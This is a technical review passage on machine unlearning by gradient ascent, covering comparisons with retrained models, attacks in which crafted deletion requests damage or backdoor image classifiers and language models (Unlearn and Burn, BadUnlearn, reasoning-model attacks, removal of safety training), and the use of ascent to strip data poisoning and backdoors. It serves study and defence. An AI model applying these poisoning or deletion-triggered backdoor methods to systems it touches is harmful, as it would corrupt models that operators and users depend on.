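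Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, tested ascent, NPO and several related methods on three newer language models. None of the methods could move a model far from its original state without reducing its general ability. They also found that these methods can leak the erased information. If the model gives the correct answer an unnaturally low probability, someone who sees the probabilities in a multiple-choice question can guess that the least likely option is correct. Lowering the probability too far can therefore defeat the purpose of unlearning even when the model remains usable.

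Scholten and colleagues do not use the forget set's answers. They ask the model the sensitive questions, pick a response that differs from the original model's, and train on it by ordinary descent. Repeating this replaces the private answer with others that were already plausible under the model. In their tests, the method kept more of the model's usefulness than other methods did for the same amount of forgetting. However, they aim to remove information from the outputs, which is less demanding than matching a retrained model.

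### Comparison with a hundred retrained models

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether ascent imitates retraining. It compares 100 models trained without the forget set with 100 unlearned models, because two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models and a comparison with a single retrained model could mislead. All the models were ResNet-9 networks, which are small image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10.

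For each image, they measured how strongly each model favoured the right class, then compared the spread of these values among the unlearned models with the spread among the retrained ones. A difference of zero would mean perfect unlearning. They tested ascent alone and ascent followed by descent on the retain set in every epoch, with many combinations of learning rate and number of steps.

Most runs either did almost nothing or broke the model. The result also depended on which images had to go:

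- When the forget set consisted of images with an especially strong influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- With random images, some runs of ascent came closer to the retrained models on the forget set, but the model deteriorated significantly.
- With another group of influential images, some runs of ascent and descent succeeded without breaking the model. They took about a quarter of the computation of retraining in order to erase 0.2% of the data.

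Ascent seemed to work on one very easy task, forgetting ten random images. A few runs matched the retrained models well, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the results with those models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that anyone who tries enough settings and reports the best one can make ascent look successful. Different images also seemed to need different numbers of steps, so one stopping time may not suit the whole forget set.

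The choice of dataset can mislead in the same way. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the original and retrained models were almost indistinguishable on the forget set, even when it contained 10% of the data, because many digits look nearly alike. A method that does almost nothing will therefore appear to succeed on MNIST. The tests of amnesiac unlearning used MNIST as one of their two datasets, so those results are weaker evidence than they seem.

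Bai and colleagues showed the first kind of failure in image tests. They erased a random 10% of the training images from an 18-layer network and compared its accuracy with that of a retrained network.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | After ascent | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | Retrained | 59.4% | 59.9% |
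| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | After ascent | 99.98% | 60.8% |

After ascent, the network still recognised almost every image it was supposed to forget. This result alone doesn't show that ascent can't work, because a larger learning rate would have changed the network more. But Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried many settings, and most of their runs went from changing the network too little to changing it too much, with no useful range in between.

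### When the forget set resembles the retained data

The table also shows that a retrained model does about as well on a random forget set as on new images. For such a model, the forget set is simply a sample of images it has never seen. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two accuracies:

P(difference ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forgotten images, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. With ten images, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no information.

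The right target for a random 10% of CIFAR-10 is therefore about 94% accuracy on the forget set. An operator who continues ascent until the model gets the forgotten images wrong has gone much too far, and has probably damaged its performance on similar images that it should still recognise. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that unlearning random sets is impossible without harming the model, but the bound doesn't prove this. The original network scores 100% on the forget set, so ascent could in principle lower its accuracy to the target and stop.

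Their analysis of logistic regression includes a case where stopping early can't help. They replace the usual loss with the simpler e^(−s), where s is the score of the right answer, and add a small penalty on large weights. An operator then combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, counting the average loss on each set equally.

For example, suppose 450 of 900 retained examples and 18 of 100 forgotten ones have a certain feature, which always points to the right answer and doesn't overlap with any other feature. With a penalty of 0.005 times the squared weight, their formulas give these weights for the feature:

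| Training | Weight of the feature |
|---|---|
| All the data | 2.81 |
| Retain set only | 2.86 |
| Descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set | 2.54 |

Deleting the forget set raises the share of examples with this feature from 46.8% to 50%, so retraining increases the feature's weight slightly. Gradient ascent lowers the weight, because the forgotten examples with this feature had helped push it up. Every ascent step, including the first, therefore moves the model further from the retrained one.

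This doesn't contradict the cancellation argument, which assumes no penalty. Here both sets of examples push the weight up and the penalty holds it back, so the gradients of the two sets point the same way, and raising the loss on one set raises it on the other. Something similar could happen in a network whose training stopped before it reached a minimum.

In an even simpler case, every example is identical, so deleting 10% of them should change nothing. But equal amounts of ascent and descent cancel, and the penalty then shrinks the weight from 3.39 to zero.

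The result depends on how the feature is distributed between the forget and retain sets. With a 10% forget set, the formulas show ascent moving the feature's weight in the wrong direction when the number of forgotten examples with the feature is between about 1% and 11% of the number of retained examples with it. If the feature is more common in the forget set than in the retain set, retraining and ascent both lower its weight, though ascent may lower it much too far. Ascent is therefore more promising for data that differs from the retained data, such as distinctive documents, than for a random sample.

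Further training on the retain set doesn't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a classifier with two parameters and 14 training points, two of which it has to forget. Two retained points lie in the same place as the forgotten ones, so ascent cancels their influence too. The classifier moves to a solution that gets 10 of the 12 retained points right, whereas retraining would get 11 right. This solution is a local minimum, so descent cannot leave it. The researchers chose the example to produce this failure and acknowledge that their theory covers only simple models.

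### Conflicting directions and smaller forget steps

Two papers from 2026 try to limit the damage by changing the step instead of looking for a better stopping time. Bai and colleagues remove the parts of an update where forgetting and retaining conflict. Suppose the forgetting part of an update is 1 in some direction and the retaining part is −0.9. Their sum is 0.1, and a step along it slightly improves forgetting but worsens the model's performance on the retained data. A small combined update can therefore result from a strong conflict, and Bai and colleagues prove that it does whenever either part is large and the sum is small enough.

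An update to a network layer is a matrix, so a standard decomposition can split it into separate directions, each with its own strength. In the image tests, Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest 30% of these directions. They added this filter to SalUn, an earlier unlearning method, and averaged the gap between the unlearned and retrained models over four measures of accuracy and privacy. The average gap fell from 1.21 to 1.10 points for a 10% forget set on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to 5.35 on Tiny ImageNet. The gains are modest, and accuracy on new Tiny ImageNet images was still 8.6 points below the retrained model's. They didn't add the filter to plain ascent, so its value there is unknown.

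Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine ascent with descent on the retain set but make the forget step only a fraction c of the retain step. The one-parameter example shows how this helps. The combined update is

θ → θ − ηθ + cη(θ − 1)

When c is 1, the two slopes cancel and the parameter moves by −η at every step indefinitely. When c is below 1, the parameter settles at −c/(1 − c), which is −1 for c = 0.5 and −0.11 for c = 0.1. The smaller step keeps the parameter from moving forever, but the model still ends up past the retrained value of 0. With c = 0.1, it ends up on the opposite side of 0 from the original model and slightly farther away.

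Tran and Woo prove a bound on the excess retain loss that grows with the square of a term containing c, which agrees with this example. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. On Tiny ImageNet with a random 30% forget set, their version of ascent and descent differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5 for descent on the retain set alone. When they erased whole classes, the two methods did about equally well.

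### How unlearning differs from an attack

Every further step helps an attacker, while an operator has to stop near a target model it doesn't have. However, the operator controls the training and can keep a copy of the original model in case the unlearned one is unusable. These advantages depend on the forget set coming from honest deletion requests, but some people may file requests to harm the model.

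| | Attack on a shared model | Unlearning by ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ordinary examples of the whole task, or an estimate of the honest updates | the forget set |
| Step size | as large as the server's rule lets through, often lengthened by a scale factor | small, and ideally smaller still for a small forget set |
| Stopping rule | none needed | essential, but the right point depends on a retrained model that the operator lacks |
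| Safeguards | the server imposes them: caps on length, robust aggregation and tests on held-out data | the operator chooses them: descent on the retain set, a penalty for drifting, a bounded loss such as NPO's and a saved copy of the model |

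## Unlearning requests used to damage a model

A deletion service that runs gradient ascent takes reversed steps on data that other people submit. The requester influences the direction of the update, while the operator sets the learning rate and the number of steps. Settings that work well for honest requests can ruin the model if an attacker designs the data to do harm.

### How submitted data steer the update

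Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the submitted data and g_R the gradient of the loss on the retained data. One ascent step on the submitted data changes the retain loss by approximately

η⟨g_R, g_F⟩ + η²κ‖g_F‖²/2

where κ is the curvature of the retain loss along g_F. In honest unlearning from a minimum, the first-order part is negative. It needn't be negative for data that played no part in training. In a well-trained network g_R is also close to zero, so the second-order part dominates. A malicious requester therefore wants a long gradient in a direction of high curvature.

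The length of the step depends on both the learning rate and the length of g_F, which varies with the data. In two-class logistic regression, for example, the length of g_F is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the submitted label. If the requester alters an example so that p falls from 99% to 1%, 1 − p rises from 0.01 to 0.99. With the operator's settings, the length of the features and the curvature unchanged, the step is then 99 times as long and the second-order part about 9,800 times as large.

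### Unlearn and Burn

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) exploited the assumption that the data in a deletion request came from the training set. They tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and a larger network, ResNeXt-50, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each request contained 10 to 100 images, and the operator ran gradient ascent for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.02 or 0.05. They chose settings under which an honest request lowered accuracy on the forgotten images by about 10–20% and barely changed accuracy on the retained ones.

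The attacker starts with genuine training images and changes their pixels slightly to make the model perform as badly as possible on the retained data after unlearning. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the model's parameters and the unlearning method. In the black-box version, the attacker can't see the parameters and must estimate the effect of each change from the model's performance.

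The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the retained data, averaged over five sets of images.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

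In the worst white-box cases, accuracy on new images fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is worse than random guessing, so that model was systematically wrong. With ten ImageNet images, the black-box attack did more damage than the white-box one, although its attacker knew less. The white-box search therefore didn't always find the most harmful changes, so its results are not an upper limit on the damage.

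The black-box results on CIFAR-10 are uncertain because the published figures conflict. The abstract gives an accuracy of 8.5% on new images, but the detailed results show a loss of at most 38 points, which would leave about 50%. The text also mentions a loss of 89.6 points on the retained data, more than twice the largest value in the corresponding table.

The attacker also needs more access than "black-box" suggests. It must run the unlearning procedure many times from the same original model and measure the loss on the retained data after each trial, which a real service is unlikely to allow. It would be more practical for the attacker to prepare the images on its own model. When Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, requests of ten images lowered the target model's accuracy on the retained data by 48 points on average, but requests of 100 images lowered it by less than 4.

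Two common safeguards, descent on the retain set and a penalty for drifting from the original model, did not help against the white-box attack. With either one, the largest losses were still between 89 and 97 points. One possible reason is that both have almost no gradient at the start, when the model still fits the retained data and hasn't drifted. An attack designed for one version of ascent also worked against the others, so the attacker doesn't need to know which version the operator uses.

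Huang and colleagues also proved that such attacks exist for a simple linear classifier with far more features than training examples. Its parameters are the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Unlearning subtracts the requested examples from this sum, which is exactly right for an honest request. But an attacker can slightly alter each requested example so that all the changes push the parameters in the same direction. To make the classifier mislabel every retained example, the attacker needs changes with a combined length of about √n times the length of one example, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 training examples and a change of 10% of each requested example's length, the attacker must request the removal of roughly 1,000 examples. The image networks were much more fragile, since ten altered images could be enough.

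### Checking whether the data are genuine

An operator could reject any unlearning request whose data don't exactly match the training set. This would catch every altered pixel, but it would also reject an honest user's request if the photograph had been recompressed since training. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a check that accepts ordinary re-encoded copies and rejects maliciously altered ones.

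The researchers first assumed that the operator stores only a short fingerprint of each training image. They tested four fingerprinting methods and LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how similar two images look. They scored each check by the probability that it rates a random malicious image as more suspicious than a random honest copy, so a useless check scores 0.5. Most scores were above 0.7 when the attacker could change the pixels freely. Limiting the size of the changes weakened the attack only slightly, but many scores fell well below 0.5 because the malicious images were now closer to the originals than the honest compressed copies were. LPIPS, which had been highly effective without the limit, became the worst of the five.

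Storing the full training images and comparing each submitted image with them pixel by pixel failed for the same reason. It is more effective to use the submitted image only to find the nearest stored one and then run ascent on the stored copy, because the altered pixels never enter the update.

The attacker can still choose which genuine images to request. Huang and colleagues tried 3,000 random selections of ten CIFAR-10 training images. The worst selection raised the error on the retained data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary one. To exploit this, an attacker would need to own suitable images and predict their effect. Ascent on small forget sets is also unstable enough that an honest request could do similar damage by accident. Since the selections were random, this could happen in about one request in 3,000.

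Some operators may be unable to use stored copies. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that hosts a model for its developer and holds only test data, because users or privacy laws may not allow it to keep the training data. The company must run the unlearning method on whatever the user uploads.

### Removing more than the request should

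Hu and colleagues studied over-unlearning, in which a manipulated request lowers accuracy more than an honest request for the same data would. Their attacker can only query the model and see the probability it assigns to each class. The attacker makes nearly invisible changes to its images that move them close to or just across the boundary between two classes.

The main unlearning method in these experiments replaces the influence of the submitted image with that of random noise. In its simplest form, it combines an ascent step on the image with a descent step on the noise, so the results don't measure the effect of ascent alone. The table shows overall accuracy on new images when the attacker requests unlearning for half of one class's training images after moving them just across the boundary.

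| Dataset | Before unlearning | After an honest request | After a manipulated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.1% | 49.7% | 49.2% |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 56.6% | 50.2% | 32.8% |

Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only slightly, partly because the requested class made up only one hundredth of the test set. Accuracy on the class itself can fall much further. On CIFAR-10, a request to unlearn 10% of the aeroplane images reduced accuracy on aeroplanes from 87.8% to 81.7% when it was honest and to about 29.5% when it was manipulated. A manipulated request to unlearn 50% of the images reduced it to about 2%.

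The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. Hu and colleagues moved 2,000 aeroplane images towards the "cat" class without crossing the class boundary, and the model then labelled 378 test aeroplanes as cats, compared with 5 after an honest request. A simpler attack that blended cat pictures into the aeroplane images lowered accuracy on cats by up to 8.1 points on CIFAR-10. Similar blends had no effect on the other two datasets, so the direction in which the attacker changes an image matters more than whether the attacker adds content to it.

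*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) extends the idea to a malicious user who knows nothing about the training data. Unlearning can also do harm that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, a few malicious requests made a model much easier to fool with altered inputs.

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier attacks of this kind for depending on targets fixed in advance, handling multiple requests inefficiently and giving unstable results because the loss isn't convex. It proposes a method meant to overcome these limits.

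### Poison that deletion activates

An attacker who contributed to the training data can prepare the damage before filing an unlearning request. For example, they can supply harmful examples along with others that cancel their effect. The trained model behaves normally until the operator deletes the cancelling examples at the attacker's request. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the result is effectively a model trained on the clean data and the remaining poison. Perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this attack, because a model retrained without the deleted examples would still learn from the poison.

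Checking such a request against stored copies of the training data doesn't help either, because every item in it can be genuine. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) presents an attack that requests the deletion of only unaltered data, and argues that no defence can fully prevent such attacks. That seems too pessimistic if the operator can find the harmful examples still in the training set, but inspecting the request alone is not enough. *BadFU* (2025) describes a similar attack on federated learning, in which a participant behaves normally during training and later activates a backdoor with a legitimate deletion request.

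Federated unlearning can also give malicious participants another chance to send updates. After a server discovers attackers and excludes them, it may rebuild the model partly from stored updates, asking the remaining participants for fresh ones in some rounds. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this process called BadUnlearn, which doesn't need a deletion request. During the rebuilding, malicious participants that behaved honestly in the original training send updates designed to keep the new model close to the poisoned one.

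In the experiments, 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, trained a model on handwritten digits. The server then removed those 20 and rebuilt the model, but 16 of the remaining 80 attacked the rebuilding. The table gives the percentage of digits the model misclassified when the server used FedRecover, an established rebuilding method.

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Rebuilt without a new attack | Rebuilt under BadUnlearn |
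|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23 | 5 | 24 |
| Median | 41 | 11 | 39 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 15 | 23 |

BadUnlearn therefore undid almost all the benefit of rebuilding. It had little effect when the original model was clean, as expected of an attack that aims to restore the original model.

Wang and colleagues also propose a defence, UnlearnGuard, which estimates participants' updates from the stored ones. The server requests a fresh update only if the estimate fails a test. The version that tests direction kept the error between 6% and 9% against BadUnlearn. However, the test printed in the paper sets a maximum on the cosine between the estimate and the stored updates, so a reversed estimate would pass. If the server can also compare a stored update with itself, the maximum is 1 and every estimate passes. The software may use a different test, but the low error could come mainly from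 relying less on new updates from participants. The server also needs the stored history, which took up to 200 gigabytes in these experiments.

### Language models

Unlearning requests to a language model can contain any text, so a forget set can include words that the model needs for unrelated tasks. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes 2025 work by Ren and colleagues in which attackers make a model less useful in general by associating common, harmless words with unlearning. The 2026 paper proposes that users name only the person or subject they want forgotten and that the operator assemble the forget set. The requester then no longer controls the exact text and loses much of their control over the direction of the model's update.

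Naming a subject still influences the update. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents an attack that uses unlearning to harm a model's knowledge of something no request named. The attack requires no access to the training data or the model's internals before deployment. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025) examines whether seemingly legitimate requests can remove a model's safety training.

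In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before answering. The attacker wants the model to give wrong answers to certain questions, supported by convincing reasoning. To do this, the attacker finds training examples whose gradients best match the desired change to the model, then asks the operator to delete them. In another version, the attacker also adds a short sequence of text to the examples in the deletion request. This generally worked better because the attacker could optimise the text directly.

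The experiments covered three reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four unlearning methods, including plain ascent and ascent with descent on the retain set. Chen and colleagues report that the attacks reliably changed both the answers and the reasoning. Another language model judged whether the reasoning fitted the answer. Each test targeted 20 examples, so the results are evidence of targeted errors, not of general collapse. The main attack used a learning rate 10 to 15 times the one they used to fine-tune the models. Since the operator controls this rate, a service that sets it lower might be harder to attack.

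A long series of honest requests can also degrade a language model. *SoK* (2025), a review of language-model unlearning, warns that a service is likely to receive far more than 20 requests and that each often reduces the model's usefulness by much more than 3%. Even if each request removed only 3% of the remaining usefulness, 20 requests would remove about 46% in total.

### Limits on what a request can do

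A cap on the total parameter change would limit the long steps that manipulated data produce, much as norm clipping limits a participant's update. Huang and colleagues didn't test one. The cap must allow changes large enough for honest unlearning, and an attacker can make changes of that size in the most harmful direction. The cap should apply to the total change since the last fully trained model, because a cap on each request would let the damage from many requests add up.

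Testing the model before release should catch the most dramatic attacks, such as one that cuts accuracy to 3.6%, and the operator could then restore a saved copy. The operator would still have to fulfil any valid deletion requests in the same batch, perhaps by retraining, so the attacker could cause expense and delay even if no user ever saw the damaged model. The operator should also test each class separately, because an attack can target one class. Huang and colleagues severely damaged a model's performance on a single CIFAR-10 class while keeping the loss on the other classes below 10%. An attack that causes wrong answers to 20 chosen questions would be much harder to detect.

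Retraining removes the requester's control over the direction of the update, because the operator never computes a gradient on the submitted data. The requester can still choose which records are removed. Huang and colleagues tested retraining with 500 random selections of CIFAR-10 images and found that the choice mattered slightly more when the request removed more of the training data.

In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) found that deleting up to 30% of the data at random and retraining barely reduced image classifiers' accuracy. They also tested SISA, which splits the data among several models and combines their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected models. SISA's accuracy fell steadily as they deleted more data, because each model had less to learn from. Random deletion is a mild test, though,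 because a determined attacker would try to delete rare or influential examples.

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a method called healing, which replaces deleted data with similar data. The operator keeps some examples out of the original training. When someone requests that an example be deleted, the operator unlearns that example and then trains on the most similar spare one. In a stricter version, the operator finds a "twin" in advance for each example it considers important or likely to be deleted. Jasiorski and colleagues tried several measures of similarity and found that the method's effectiveness depended on many factors.

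Healing is better suited to the loss of useful data than to the sudden collapse in *Unlearn and Burn*. Training on ten ordinary images is unlikely to repair a network ruined by ten altered ones. The spare examples also can't be used to train the original model, and finding close matches takes a lot of extra data. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that a very similar replacement restores some of what the operator has just removed. If the replacement shows the same person or repeats the same text, it could defeat the purpose of the request.

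### How widely such services exist

In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because operators had not yet deployed machine unlearning widely. *SoK* calls loss of usefulness the most critical obstacle to deployment. The experiments described here show what attacks a deletion service could face, but the researchers attacked models they ran themselves, so the results don't measure how often anyone has tried such attacks.

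Companies do face demands to delete data, but they can meet them without gradient ascent. According to Hu and colleagues, in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo storage company Ever delete both users' data and the models trained on it. The summary of *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* cites Stability AI's announcement that artists could have their work removed from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.0, an image generator. Removing work before training doesn't require applying reversed updates to a trained model.

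## Gradient ascent used to remove poison

An operator can also use gradient ascent to repair a poisoned model. If the model learned a harmful behaviour from certain examples, raising the loss on those examples should weaken the behaviour. In published experiments, results range from almost complete removal of a backdoor to a model that guesses at random.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) used gradient ascent during training to stop a model from keeping a backdoor. The method is for someone who controls the training but doesn't know which examples contain the attacker's trigger, or whether any do.

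The method exploits how quickly networks learn backdoors. When the researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, the average loss on the poisoned examples always fell much faster than the loss on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is usually a simple pattern that always appears with the same class, so a network learns it sooner than it learns to tell cats from dogs.

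Simply picking the examples with the lowest loss is unreliable, because easy clean examples soon have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore replace each example's usual loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

where γ is a threshold. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign becomes negative, so the same update is an ascent step that pushes the loss back up. With γ = 0.5, this holds clean examples near a probability of 61% for the right answer, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that many escape.

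Training then has three stages:

1. After 20 epochs with the threshold, the operator isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
2. The operator trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
3. For the last 20 epochs, the operator combines ascent on the isolated examples with descent on the rest, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate.

In a test with BadNets, an attack that adds a small fixed pattern to images, all the isolated CIFAR-10 examples were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the threshold. The isolated set contained 500 images, so another 4,500 poisoned images stayed in the training data.

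Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. With their method, the average rate over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, ranging from 0% to 29.8% for individual attacks. Accuracy on clean images averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training on the poisoned data and 89.1% for ordinary training on clean data. The abstract's claim that the method matches training on clean data is therefore somewhat overstated.

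Discarding the 500 isolated images and retraining left the BadNets success rate at 100%, whereas ascent on them reduced it to 3%. The loss in the last stage averages the isolated examples and the rest separately, which helps explain the difference. Poisoned examples make up only 9% of the rest, so if all poisoned examples have similar gradients, ascent on the trigger is about 11 times as strong as descent. This ratio falls to 2 when half of the data is poisoned and to 1.4 when 70% is. The table shows the attack success rate in each case, with 1% of the data isolated.

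| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small fixed pattern | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan, a watermark | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend, a pattern over the whole image | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic, a trigger that varies between images | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) notes that ascent on a few clean examples is enough to make a model lose its main ability, and deliberately uses this effect to produce a model that responds to the trigger but does little else. However, when Li and colleagues applied their method to a dataset without poison, every isolated image was clean, yet accuracy was 88.4%, less than a percentage point below normal training. The low learning rate and the descent on the other examples probably limited the damage.

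An attacker might evade the method by making poisoned examples slower to learn, a possibility Li and colleagues leave to future work. They also tested a way to repair finished models. It uses an existing tool, Neural Cleanse, to reconstruct likely triggers from 500 clean images, then applies gradient ascent to images with these triggers. This reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 0.1% and 5.3% and lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 points.

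### Ascent inside a ball

*Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022) uses ascent to remove one participant's contribution from a federated model. The method is meant for groups such as banks or hospitals, where each participant holds a lot of data and plain ascent on all of it would ruin the model.

The departing participant first computes a reference model, the average of the other participants' latest local models. With five equal participants, it multiplies the shared parameters by five, subtracts its own local parameters and divides by four. Starting from this reference model, it takes ascent steps on its own data. If a step takes the parameters farther than a distance δ from the reference model θ_ref, the participant moves them back to the surface of a ball of radius δ:

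θ → θ_ref + δ(θ − θ_ref)/‖θ − θ_ref‖

The remaining participants then train the result for a few more rounds.

The ball limits the total displacement however many steps follow, so unlike a stopping rule, it doesn't depend on knowing when the model matches a retrained one. In the earlier one-parameter example, fifty ascent steps raised the retain loss to 43. With a reference value of 0 and a radius of 0.2, the parameter would stop at −0.2, where the retain loss is 0.02.

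The radius still matters, since even a short move in the worst direction can ruin a network. Halimi and colleagues set it to a third of the average distance between the reference model and a random one, which is large enough to allow a lot of damage. The later training therefore probably does part of the repair.

In one experiment, five participants trained a classifier on handwritten digits, and one of them had put a backdoor trigger in 66% of its images. After gradient ascent and one round of further training, accuracy on clean images was 95.3% and the backdoor worked on 11.4% of images with the trigger. Retraining needed more than five rounds to do as well. To reach 98.13% accuracy, participants exchanged 167 megabytes using ascent and 453 megabytes using retraining.

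The experiments don't isolate the effect of the ball, because the method also clips gradients and has an early-stopping rule. As printed, that rule ends ascent when the model comes close to the departing participant's own last model, so it would not stop a model that was drifting away. The ball is more likely to prevent that drift, although clipping and the fixed number of epochs also limit how far the model can move.

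The method also relies on the departing participant to perform the ascent. A hospital that finds corrupted scans in its own data has reason to cooperate, but an attacker doesn't.

*FedCARE* (2026) replaces the limit on distance with one on the loss. It generates a substitute dataset to represent what the model should keep, then takes the step closest to plain ascent that satisfies a constraint on the loss for this dataset. Unlike a distance limit, this constraint accounts for the step's direction. But it relies on a first-order approximation, so it could miss damage caused by the loss's curvature when the step is long.

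### Failures with fully identified poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave seven unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The methods included plain ascent and ascent combined with descent on the retain set. The researchers tested three kinds of poison:

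- Targeted poison makes the model misclassify particular inputs.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy in general.
- Gaussian poison adds random noise to training examples. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace in the model that shows whether unlearning has worked.

No method completely removed any of the poisons. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after indiscriminate poisoning of an 18-layer network. Unlearning and retraining both took ten epochs.

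| Share of data poisoned | Before unlearning | Plain ascent | Descent on clean data | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 81.7% | 10% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| 2% | 77.2% | 10% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 2.5% | 69.6% | 10% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Plain ascent and ascent combined with descent on the retain set both reduced the network to random guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues searched over learning rates and reported the best accuracy, so leaving the network unchanged would have been better than any setting they tried.

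Their main explanation is that poison moves a model much farther than the same amount of clean data, so unlearning needs more steps than were allowed. This could explain why some methods left the poison in place, but not why ascent destroyed the model. The attacker designed the indiscriminate poison so that its gradient would cancel the clean data's gradient at a bad set of parameters. Near those parameters, a short ascent step on the poison should therefore help, as in ordinary unlearning. The model's collapse suggests that ascent went too far.

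Ascent partly removed targeted and Gaussian poison from the image network, but accuracy fell by significantly more than 10%. It worked less well on GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model that the researchers trained to classify film reviews. The targeted attack on GPT-2 used the word "Disney" as a trigger, so ascent can fail against a backdoor even when the operator has identified every poisoned example. The image tests didn't include a visible trigger like the one in BadNets, so they don't contradict the results of Li and colleagues.

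*MUBox* (2025), which tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with all the poisoned data identified, also found that success varied greatly with the type and amount of poison. One method, PGU, could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues still conclude that unlearning methods are not "ready for prime time".

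### Partly identified poison

An operator who checks a random sample of a large dataset will find only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting task corrective unlearning. Retraining on the remaining data is no longer the right standard because that data still contains poison.

They added a trigger to 1% of the training images and varied the share of these images that the operator had identified. Retraining without the identified images didn't weaken the backdoor at all when the operator knew less than 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, about 100 undiscovered images were therefore enough to preserve it.

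Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that shrinks the parameters most important to the identified poison, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points. It failed completely when the poison was cats labelled as dogs and vice versa. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended unusually strongly on a few parameters, while the confusion between classes was spread over many.

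Plain ascent was not tested, but one tested method, SCRUB, similarly moves the model's answers away from the labels on the identified poison. It worked well on medical scans with two classes, even when the operator had found little of the poison. Rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one when there are two classes, but with ten classes it leaves nine possible answers, and ascent doesn't indicate which is correct.

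*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapts Selective Synaptic Dampening to change more parameters in stages until the trigger stops working. This reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) calls Potion the state of the art for removing poison, but notes that no method in Goel and colleagues' benchmark satisfactorily corrected the confusion between classes from partial information. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods degrade rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the poison.

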